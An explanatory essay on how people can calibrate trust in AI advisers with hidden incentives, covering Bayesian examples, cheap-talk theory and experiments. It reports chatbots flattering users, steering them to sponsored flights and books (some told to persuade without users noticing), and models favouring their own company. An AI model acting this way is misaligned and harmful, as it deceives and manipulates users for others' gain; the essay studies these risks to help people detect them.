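# How people can calibrate trust in AI advisers whose incentives are hidden

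## What calibrated trust is and why hidden incentives make it hard

An adviser is a person or an AI system that knows something its user does not and recommends what to believe or do. Doctors and insurance brokers are advisers, and so are chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. By 2025, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that most of these users' messages ask for information or practical guidance.

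People ask an adviser who knows more than they do, but the same gap in knowledge keeps them from checking the answer. If one answer also benefits the adviser more than another, the user may end up worse off and never find out. An incentive is anything that makes one recommendation better than another for the adviser or those behind it, such as a broker's commission. For an AI system, the term also covers what training rewarded, because a system trained on people's ratings learns to produce answers that earn high ratings, whether or not it makes sense to say that it wants them. A hidden incentive is one that nobody tells the user about and that the user cannot directly inspect. Steering means pushing a user towards an option because it serves someone else.

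Two companies can be involved in providing an AI adviser. The developer trains the model, and the operator runs the service and gives the model its instructions. Sometimes one company does both.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A user in a hurry may rely on a chatbot she doesn't much trust, and another user may trust a chatbot but never act on its advice.

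Calibrated trust means relying on advice as much as its reliability in that kind of case warrants. The idea grew out of research on workplace automation, where operators had to decide when to let a machine run without stepping in. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities", and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adopts this definition for lawyers who use AI. Lee and See also wanted people to match their trust to each function of a system instead of the system as a whole. A chatbot may be almost always right when explaining what an insurance excess is but much worse at choosing a policy for someone, so anyone who trusts it equally for both jobs will trust it too much or too little for at least one of them.

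Researchers usually measure calibration by how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. Under the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, even if she gets good results, because she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. This standard is demanding. A user who cannot tell which answers are wrong can still know that about nine in ten are right, and allow for a one-in-ten chance of error in each.

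Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a deeper objection to calibrated trust in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, which is that calibration assumes someone can judge whether the AI system's output was correct. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well placed, but it didn't help her because length was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change a user's beliefs and goals, and therefore the standard by which the user judges it.

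This narrows the idea of calibrated trust but doesn't invalidate it. Once a buyer has decided what she needs to insure and what she can pay, the question of which of two insurance policies is better has an answer. If the adviser helps her decide those things too, the answer depends partly on the adviser. Without saying anything false, a chatbot could persuade a customer to care about the one feature in which the sponsored policy excels.

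### Competence and motive

Advice can fail because the adviser does not know the answer, or because the adviser's interests differ from those of the person being advised. Lay people's trust in experts roughly follows this division. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026) relies on research that divides this trust into judgements of expertise, which concern competence, and judgements of integrity and benevolence, which concern motive.

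The philosopher Hein Duijf, in *Should one trust experts?* (2021), put competence and motive into one small model. A layperson has to choose between two options, one of which serves her better. On her own she would pick it with probability L. The expert judges the facts correctly with probability E, which is higher than L. Their interests align with probability α (alpha), and otherwise they conflict completely, so that the expert recommends whatever looks worse for her. The advice can then turn out well for her in two ways. The expert may be on her side and right, or against her and mistaken. She should defer if these together are at least as likely as her own success:

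L ≤ αE + (1 − α)(1 − E)

In Duijf's example, a family doctor is right 90% of the time and shares the patient's interests on 80% of occasions. The doctor's advice is good for the patient in 74% of cases, 72% where the doctor is right and their interests match, plus 2% where the doctor is wrong and their interests conflict. The patient should therefore defer unless she would do better than 74% by herself. Interests need not match perfectly for deference to make sense, but if they match half the time or less, she should never defer. Below half, a more competent expert gives good advice less often. If interests match 40% of the time, an expert who is right 60% of the time gives good advice in 48% of cases, while one who is right 90% of the time does so in only 42%. People should therefore ask whose interests a chatbot serves before they find its skill reassuring.

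In this model, an expert with E = 0.6 and fully aligned interests gives good advice 60% of the time. So does an expert who is never wrong about the facts and whose interests align 60% of the time. Duijf shows that no record of advice and outcomes, however long, can distinguish the two, and that infinitely many other pairs of values fit the same record. The difference hardly matters for the next question of the same sort, since the advice is equally good either way, but it matters when the subject changes. The infallible adviser may be excellent on any topic where nobody behind it has a stake, while the less knowledgeable one may be no better than before.

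### Where an AI adviser's leanings come from

People can often infer a broker's motives from who pays whom. An AI system can acquire a bias in four places.

- Training that rewards user approval. An update of OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days, by the account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
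- The operator's instructions. When Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, merely suggested to 23 models that they favour sponsoring airlines, 18 recommended a much dearer sponsored flight more than half the time.
- The developer's commercial interests. A developer that profits from longer conversations gains from a model that agrees where it ought to object, which is the conflict of interest at the centre of *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026).
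- Goals learned in training that nobody chose. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which the developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, worry that a model drilled always to recommend professional help might become one that cares more about covering itself than about the person asking.

The evidence behind these four is uneven. OpenAI released its flattering model to the public, and Wu and colleagues ran controlled trials. The argument about engagement is based on what developers stand to gain, and by that argument the conflict exists even where no harm follows. Askell and Carlsmith offer a hypothetical case, though they say outright that training is far from perfect and could leave a model with harmful values.

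The four can also overlap. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o, on its public website, favoured its own name over Google's Gemini in 98% of its pairings, and across the experiments the models also favoured their own companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model in a single line that it was a rival, the preference mostly moved to the rival. A model's preference for its own company suits the developer commercially, but nothing in the experiments suggests that any company asked for it.

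Who could warn a user about an AI adviser's leaning depends on where the leaning came from. An operator knows what instructions it wrote. A developer knows what it rewarded but may misjudge the effect, as OpenAI did when most of its tests of the April update looked good. If the leaning comes from a goal that nobody chose, there may be no one able to disclose it.

### A worked example: two insurance policies

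A user asks which of two insurance policies, A or B, is better for her. Before hearing any advice, she thinks each is equally likely to be better. This 50% probability is her prior, and her probability after taking the advice into account is her posterior. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating the posterior from the prior, using how likely she would be to hear this advice if A were better and how likely if B were better.

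She assumes that an unpaid adviser is right 90% of the time and that an adviser paid by the company that sells A always says "A". She puts the chance that her adviser is paid at 30%. Out of 1,000 users in her position, she would expect the following:

| | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Paid adviser says "A" | 150 | 150 |
| Unpaid adviser says "A" | 315 | 35 |
| Unpaid adviser says "B" | 35 | 315 |

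If A is better, she hears "A" with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93. If B is better, she still hears "A" with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. Since both policies were equally likely to be better at the start, the probability that A is better after the adviser says "A" is 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37), or about 72%.

Now suppose the adviser says "B". Only an unpaid adviser ever does, and unpaid advisers are right 90% of the time, so B is better with probability 0.63 / 0.70 = 90%. Advice against the suspected interest keeps its full weight. The suspicion of payment costs the user 18 points of confidence when she hears "A" and nothing at all when she hears "B". (A craftier paid adviser, who said "B" now and then for the look of it, would spoil some of this.)

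Of the 650 users who hear "A", 300 have a paid adviser, so hearing it should also make her more suspicious that hers is paid, raising her estimate of that chance from 30% to about 46%.

This adviser is right 78% of the time across all its advice. A user who knew only that figure would trust both recommendations equally, which is too much for "A" and too little for "B". To calibrate their trust, the user also needs to know which way the adviser leans.

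A hidden incentive keeps the user from telling which recommendation she can safely act on and which she ought to check. Suppose she still puts the chance of payment at 30% but has no idea which insurer would be paying, so she allows 15% for each. She hears "A" with probability 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78 if A is better, and with probability 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22 if B is better. Her posterior is 78% after either recommendation, although the adviser is as accurate overall as before. The 30% is itself a guess, and her posterior can depend heavily on it. In the original example, where only A's seller might pay, her posterior after "A" would be 83% with a 10% chance of payment and 63% with a 50% chance.

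### Five conditions for learning from an adviser

The user in the example began with a good deal of knowledge. She knew how often an honest adviser is right, how common payment is and what it buys. Real users have to get such figures from somewhere, and an adviser's behaviour can teach them reliably only under certain conditions:

1. The user can tell what the adviser, or whoever is behind it, stands to gain.
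2. Outcomes come to light, and the user can trace them to the advice.
3. The adviser loses something when it misleads.
4. The adviser behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.
5. A source exists that is independent of the adviser.

A user who knows what the adviser gains can give "B" full weight, while one who doesn't must stay at 78% either way. AI services often withhold this information. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions.

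Jones and colleagues tested directly whether seeing outcomes helps people learn which advisers to trust. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the chatbots apart, siding with the always-right one 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who never saw the answers sided with the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a gap too small to count as a real difference. They had only five short conversations, on questions picked because people tend to get them wrong, but people who need advice are usually in a similar position. Insurance advice is even harder to judge, because a buyer finds out how good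 her policy is only when she makes a claim, perhaps years later, and she seldom learns what the policy she turned down would have paid.

If she can't see how the advice turns out, she would probably struggle to judge the adviser by how often it disagrees with her. In Duijf's model, a layperson who is right 60% of the time and an expert who is right 80% of the time disagree in 56% of cases if their interests always conflict and in 44% if they never do. She would need a great many conversations to notice that difference.

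The third condition concerns consequences. A broker caught misleading clients can lose them and perhaps a licence. When a chatbot misleads customers, any loss falls on the companies behind it, and only if the customers notice and leave. Customers who don't learn how the advice turned out are less likely to notice, which weakens this condition too. The model changes only if somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions.

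Checking an adviser is informative only if the adviser behaves similarly when it isn't being checked. A paid broker who could recognise inspectors would give them honest advice and go on selling A to everyone else, so an ordinary customer could learn nothing from a spotless inspection report.

Finally, whether advisers are independent depends on what influences their advice, not on how many there are. If the seller of policy A pays for two chatbots' recommendations, a user who hears "A" from both has learned no more than she did from the first.

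## Discounting advice when you know what the adviser wants

Advice is easiest to discount when the user knows what the adviser stands to gain. A customer who learns that her broker earns a commission on policy A still has to decide how much less to trust his advice. That depends on how much he cares about her interests and on whether she tends to benefit when he does.

### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

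Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, built both considerations into a model of a speaker who recommends something and a listener who must decide what to make of it. If the listener takes an action a, she receives a reward R_L(a) and the speaker receives a reward R_S(a). In choosing what to recommend, the speaker weighs the two together:

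λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

The weight λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. At 0 he considers only his own reward, and at 1 only the listener's. He expects his advice to influence her, and he usually recommends whatever gives the largest weighted total of the two rewards, though he sometimes makes mistakes. The listener estimates how likely this speaker would have been to make the recommendation if the option were good for her, and how likely if it were bad. Then she applies Bayes' rule, as the insurance customer did with her possibly paid adviser.

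Suppose someone recommends that she switch to a new credit card. The new card and her old one are equally likely to be the better one for her. The better card is worth 1 to her and the worse card 0. The speaker may also get a referral bonus, worth 1 to him, if she switches. Assume that he recommends the new card half the time when he is indifferent, and 98% of the time when it gives him a total that is higher by 1. Once he has recommended it, the probability that the new card is better for her is:

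| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 69% | 52% |
| Close friend (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% |

Even without a bonus, the stranger's advice is of little use to her because he hardly cares which card suits her. With a bonus, he would recommend the new card 98% of the time if it were better for her and 92% of the time if it were worse, so his recommendation is only weak evidence that it is better. The friend would recommend a worse card only 8% of the time, because the bonus matters little to him compared with her interests.

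This discounting of the stranger's advice is usually called "explaining away". His recommendation could have two causes, the quality of the card and the bonus. Once the listener learns of the bonus, she no longer needs the quality of the card to explain why he recommended it. Her confidence falls back towards the 50% she began with, but not below it, because the bonus doesn't make the card any worse. A user who treats a paid recommendation as proof that the product is bad has therefore discounted too much.

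All this assumes that the speaker's reward is unrelated to the listener's. If the two tend to go together, a large bonus for him suggests that the option is good for her too. Oktar and colleagues measure this link with a number ρ (rho), which is 0 when the rewards are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. If the speaker's reward is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the option is good for the listener is (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρx before he recommends anything. With ρ = 0.5, a full bonus raises this probability from 50% to 75%, and no bonus lowers it to 25%. In the credit-card example, the stranger's recommendation would then raise it to 43% without a bonus and 76% with one. The bonus therefore makes her more confident in the option he recommends, whereas it made his advice almost worthless when the rewards were unrelated.

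### Whether people discount in this way

Oktar and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments in the United States. In the first, 626 participants each read about a recommended credit card, house or medicine. Those who read about the credit card imagined it being recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, they rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each person cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers fed those ratings into the model.

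Larger bonuses lowered participants' confidence in the card, but less so when the advice came from someone close to them. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for medicines, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with individual participants' ratings was lower, averaging .60.

People might have produced these ratings without any backwards reasoning. A much cruder rule, subtracting the size of the incentive from the speaker's benevolence, fitted the first experiment slightly better than the model did. To test between the two explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment for which they predict different ratings. They told 555 new participants that the two parties would split the referral bonus, that the houses with high commissions also sold at steep discounts, or that drug companies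 paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

Larger incentives now raised participants' confidence. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at .96 in all three versions, while the subtraction rule's correlated at −.59 for credit cards, −.21 for houses and −.49 for medicines. No single simple rule fits both experiments, though the researchers acknowledge that people might switch between simple rules depending on the situation.

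The experiments are weaker evidence about whether people discount by the right amount. The model used each participant's own view of how much a friend or doctor cares about her, so someone who badly misjudged her doctor would still count as reasoning well. The researchers also excluded people who didn't understand that a bigger reward is better for the adviser (44 in the first experiment and 65 in the second), and another 83 in the second who didn't understand that the rewards went together. The high correlations therefore apply to people who understood the incentive.

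All the advisers in these vignettes were human, and λ is harder to estimate for a chatbot. People can judge a friend's benevolence from years of behaviour, including times when the friend gave something up to help them. How a chatbot weighs its user's interests against a sponsor's depends on its training and its operator's instructions, and it can easily be made to sound warm whichever interests it favours.

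### When people know the incentive and still don't adjust

In an experiment in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023), people knew the adviser's incentive but did not adjust for it. Thaler assigned 750 American social media users, half of them Democrats or Democratic leaners and half Republicans, to be senders or receivers. A typical question asked whether the rate of violent felonies among undocumented immigrants in Texas was greater or less than 213 per 100,000. The sender learned the right answer and chose to send the receiver either a true or a false message. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true.

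Thaler paid some senders according to how truthful the receivers rated their messages, and paid others regardless of the ratings. Tying pay to ratings made senders 7.3 percentage points more likely to send a false message, an increase of about a third. Senders expected receivers to believe news that favoured the receiver's party, and sent it even when it was false. When the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party, tying pay to ratings raised the rate of false messages by 10.7 points.

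Receivers rated the paid senders 0.3 points more truthful than the unpaid ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Thaler told them in every round how he was paying the sender, and they had all played the sender's role in a practice round, so ignorance of the incentives doesn't explain the result. They did take the sender's party into account, giving 6 points more credence to messages from their own party.

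In another experiment, most senders were willing to give up some of their possible winnings to learn the receiver's party on political questions. They used this information to choose false messages more often.

Investors have made a similar mistake with their own money. Brokerage analysts have reasons to rate shares generously, because a "buy" brings in more trading commission than a "sell" and keeps the company's managers friendly. The pressure is stronger if the analyst's firm belongs to an investment bank that is selling the company's new shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that only 4.5% of recommendations were negative. They also examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002, using trade size to distinguish institutions from individuals.

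Large traders in effect read every recommendation as one step lower than stated. They did not react to "buy", and they sold on "hold". Small traders took the words literally, buying on "buy" and doing nothing on "hold", and they responded just as strongly to analysts whose firms had a stake in the company. Not knowing which analysts had such ties could explain part of this, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that analysts' recommendations were generally biased upward, so even a small investor who knew nothing about a particular analyst should have discounted "hold".

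An adviser can also mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Suppose a drug helps either 80% of patients or 20%, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. If she hears that a patient picked at random improved, she should be 80% confident that the drug is the better one. But if the investigator looked through ten patients for one who had improved, he would almost certainly find one if the drug were the better one, and would find one 89% of the time if it were the worse. The same report should then raise her confidence only from 50% to 53%.

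In Fang and colleagues' computer simulations, listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them learned fast from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Listeners who considered what else the speaker could have said came closer to the truth, but took longer. Real people seem to find this task hard. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. Some clue-givers were helpful, some gave clues at random, and some chose clues that were true but misleading. Participants usually recognised the unhelpful clue-givers but struggled to work out how they were being misled. They assumed helpful intent unless they received explicit feedback, and even then they did not correct for it fully.

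People discounted well in one set of experiments and badly in the others. The difference probably depends more on how obvious the incentive's effect is than on whether the incentive is stated, because Thaler stated it too. A $1,000 bonus for recommending a card plainly gives the adviser a reason to recommend it. A payment for being rated truthful sounds like a reason to tell the truth, and the receiver has to work out that it rewards telling people what they would like to hear. Participants in the rectangle game had an even harder task, because knowing that someone wants to mislead you does not tell you which of his true clues to distrust.

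Participants in the vignettes also rated the same card with bonuses of nothing, $10, $100 and $1,000, so they could easily tell that the question was about incentives. Each of Thaler's receivers met senders under only one payment scheme and had nothing to compare it with. Having money at stake doesn't seem to be enough to make people discount advice, either. The vignettes were hypothetical, whereas Thaler rewarded accurate ratings and the small investors were risking their savings.

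People who use chatbots are mostly in the harder position, because they hear one recommendation at a time and can't compare it with what an unpaid adviser would have said. A sponsored flight is at least like the referral bonus, since anyone who knows about the sponsorship can tell which way it biases the advice. Training on users' ratings is much more like Thaler's payment scheme. It also sounds reassuring, but its effect on any given answer depends on what the user already hoped to hear. OpenAI's withdrawn update, which flattered users, is an example of the same incentive at work.

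A user can at least ask herself what the adviser would have said if the truth had been different, as the vigilant listeners in Fang and colleagues' simulations were built to do. If a chatbot would have called her business plan promising whether or not it was, she learns nothing about the plan from its praise.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

The advice discussed so far has been a simple recommendation for or against something, but many questions have an answer on a scale, such as how much insurance cover to buy. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed why, if both sides are strategic, a customer who knows the adviser's bias can't recover the truth by subtracting the exaggeration. They studied what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be verified.

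Let the right amount of cover for a customer be ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows ω. The customer hears his message and buys an amount a. She wants a to be as close as possible to ω, and her loss is (a − ω)². He would like her to buy a bit more than she needs, and his loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is his bias. Both know b.

Suppose b is 0.12 and the right amount is 0.50, so the adviser wants the customer to choose 0.62. If she believes whatever number she hears, he will report 0.62. If she learns to subtract 0.12, he will report 0.74. If she then subtracts 0.24, he will report 0.86. No way of reading exact numbers is stable, because he always gains by adding more than she subtracts.

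Vaguer messages can be stable. Suppose the adviser reports only which of several intervals ω lies in, and the customer buys the amount at the middle of that interval. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, and the amounts she buys a₁, a₂ and so on. An adviser who finds that ω lies exactly on the boundary t_j must be indifferent between reporting the interval below it and the interval above it. Otherwise advisers just to one side of the boundary would misreport. His ideal amount, t_j + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts the customer might buy:

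t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Each of those amounts is itself the midpoint of an interval, so a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 and a_{j+1} = (t_j + t_{j+1})/2. Putting these into the first equation and multiplying by 4 gives 4t_j + 4b = t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}, which rearranges to:

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The intervals must fit between 0 and 1, so a larger bias b leaves room for fewer of them. With N intervals, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, and N intervals are possible only if this length is above zero.

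With b = 0.12, three intervals would require a first interval of negative length, so there can be at most two. The first runs from 0 to (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the second from 0.26 to 1. The customer buys 0.13 if she hears "low" and 0.63 if she hears "high". If the true value is exactly 0.26, the adviser would ideally have her buy 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63, so he is indifferent, as required. If the true value is 0.20, his ideal is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so he honestly reports "low" despite his bias.

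"Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the answer to about a quarter of the scale, while "high" leaves almost three quarters of it open. As in the insurance example, advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves more weight.

The customer still benefits from asking. Without advice, she would buy 0.50 and her average loss would be 0.083, compared with 0.035 when the adviser can point her to one of the two intervals. But at a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible and the adviser can tell her nothing.

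Even when the adviser's bias is small, the customer and adviser can do no better than these intervals. There is always another stable outcome, in which the customer ignores everything the adviser says and the adviser, knowing this, has no reason to say anything meaningful.

The adviser loses by this too. His average loss is 0.050 with the two intervals, but it would be only 0.014 if he could commit to reporting ω exactly and she believed him.

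Crawford and Sobel proved that stable communication takes this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem still holds.

### Putting language models in the adviser's place

People in laboratory versions of this game tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, and language models reveal much more than people do. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the adviser's role to eight models in a study of 39,569 calls. They told each model the true value, the payoff rule and its own bias, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. In some prompts they stressed honesty, in some they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in some they did neither.

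The score for how much the messages revealed runs from 0, where a message reveals nothing about the true value, to 1, where it reveals the value completely. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Score in theory | Average score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
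| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias (ω + b) instead of giving vague answers. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff made almost no difference.

A lack of understanding doesn't explain this well. Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked these four directly which amounts would be ideal for the receiver and for the sender, the models got both right 41 times out of 45. When told how many intervals the theory allows, they stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, since the formula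 is standard and very likely appears in their training data.

This study does not show that language models are honest even when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from past messages and true values how to decode each model's reports. A sender that adds 0.12 every time gains nothing, because the program subtracts it. Vagueness would have left the sender worse off, and when the researchers' hint led models towards it, their losses usually rose. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the study leaves open what these models would do in a setting where vagueness benefits them.

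### Subtracting a bias of unknown size

If an adviser always reports the truth plus a constant bias, a user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true value exactly. For example, if the report is 0.62 and the bias is 0.12, the true value is 0.50. A strategic adviser would have told her only that the value was "high".

She needs to know the bias, though, and she can't tell it from the report. A report of 0.62 means 0.62 if the bias is 0 and 0.50 if it is 0.12. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her best choice is 0.56, which is wrong by 0.06 either way. A report below 0.12 could come only from the unbiased adviser and one above 1 only from the biased adviser, but any report in between could come from either. She would have to learn the true values afterwards and compare them with the reports to find out which adviser she has.

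Too much suspicion harms her as much as too little. If she subtracts 0.12 from an unbiased adviser's report, she buys 0.12 too little cover, an error as large as if she had believed a biased adviser. But if she takes a report of the truth plus 0.12 at face value, her loss is only 0.014, less than half her average loss with the strategic adviser and his two intervals. A precise answer with a moderate lean can therefore be more useful than a vague one, even to someone who doesn't correct for the lean.

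The outlook is worse when the adviser is strategic and the user is unsure of his motives. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who don't know whether an analyst's interests match their own. Any doubt about this, however small, prevents the analyst from revealing everything he knows. Under certain conditions, an analyst who is on the investors' side can credibly pass on bad news about a share, but he can never credibly pass on good news. This is because an analyst who wants to push the share would copy an honest analyst's praise, so that praise from either sounds the same, but would have no wish to copy a warning.

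Investors therefore trust an honest analyst less because dishonest ones exist. An AI system that recommends its developer's product on merit faces the same difficulty, since a system built to favour the product would give the same answer. Morgan and Stocken also show that this distrust can by itself lead to coarse categories like the "buy" and "hold" that brokerages use. A broad rating may be the most information a distrustful audience can get from an analyst.

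How well the truth-plus-bias result applies to real AI advisers depends on where their biases come from. Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote the bias into the prompt as a number. The closest equivalent in practice is an operator's instruction to favour a sponsor, which rarely includes a number. The models in Wu and colleagues' airline trials differed in how far they followed the same suggestion, so a user who had read the suggestion would have known the direction of the bias but not its size.

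A bias from training resembles the one in the experiment even less. The model may have no set amount that it adds, and its bias may vary in size from one subject to the next and even change direction. A model that has learned to please will understate the cover needed by a customer who hopes to pay little and overstate it for an anxious one, so no single number b would correct its advice to both.

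A user who can only put limits on the adviser's bias may still be able to act. If she is confident that the adviser never understates and exaggerates by no more than 0.12, then when it reports 0.62, the right amount of cover is between 0.50 and 0.62. If the insurer sells only three levels, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, then 0.55 is the closest to every amount in that range, and she can buy it without finding out exactly how biased the adviser is.

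## Whether people notice steering, and what labels and disclosure change

A user who doesn't know that someone is paying for her AI adviser's recommendations has no reason to discount them, unless she notices that it keeps pushing one option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often people notice such steering in two preregistered experiments.

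### Shopping for a book with a persuasive chatbot

The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it after the study. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, without telling most participants. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and a shopper unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

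Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2 and came in four versions:

- The placement version showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- The persuasion version had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored books.
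- The labelled version had the same instructions, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- The concealed version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
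| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and the five models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, that share fell by about a third, but it was still 14 percentage points higher than with neutral placement.

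To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and asked those who said yes to name the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's score was the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The persuasion group's average of 17.9% therefore reflects both how many people noticed something and how accurate they were. Most of the failure came from not noticing, since people who did notice usually named the right books.

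A user who notices no bias has learned little about whether her chatbot is trying to persuade her. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that the chatbot has instructions to persuade her or merely lists sponsored products first. In the experiment, 77.7% of people in the persuasion group and 89.3% of those in the placement group reported no bias. By Bayes' rule, noticing no bias lowers her probability of persuasion only from 50% to 47%, or to 49% if a persuasive chatbot would also conceal its purpose. Noticing bias raises it to 68%, or to 58% with concealment.

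Even these detection rates may be too high, because asking people about bias can make them suspicious. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) avoids this problem by having participants describe in their own words what the AI assistant was trying to achieve, before they learned of its hidden incentive.

Fact-checking would not have helped the shoppers much either, because Salvi and colleagues found few outright falsehoods in the transcripts. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, tied them to what shoppers said they liked, and gave the other books a caveat or a line of plain description. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

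People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been discouraging or perfunctory about the alternatives. The chatbots chose their own techniques, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that shoppers can learn more from how a chatbot treats the options it doesn't recommend than from its praise for the one it does. Concealment weakens this clue too, shrinking the gap in length to 29 words.

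### Whether the steering did any harm

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had truly convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure should have taken the money.

This is weaker evidence that the chatbots left people with books they would enjoy. Nobody had read the book yet, and a shopper's opinion of it came partly from the chatbot, so a chatbot that oversold a poor book would also increase the share of people who kept it. Most participants can't have felt strongly about their choice, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

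The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion and by 3 points in the placement group. In the search page group it fell by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, while 5 people switched the other way. Most people stood by their choice, though some of them had picked an unsponsored book and so had no reason to change their minds.

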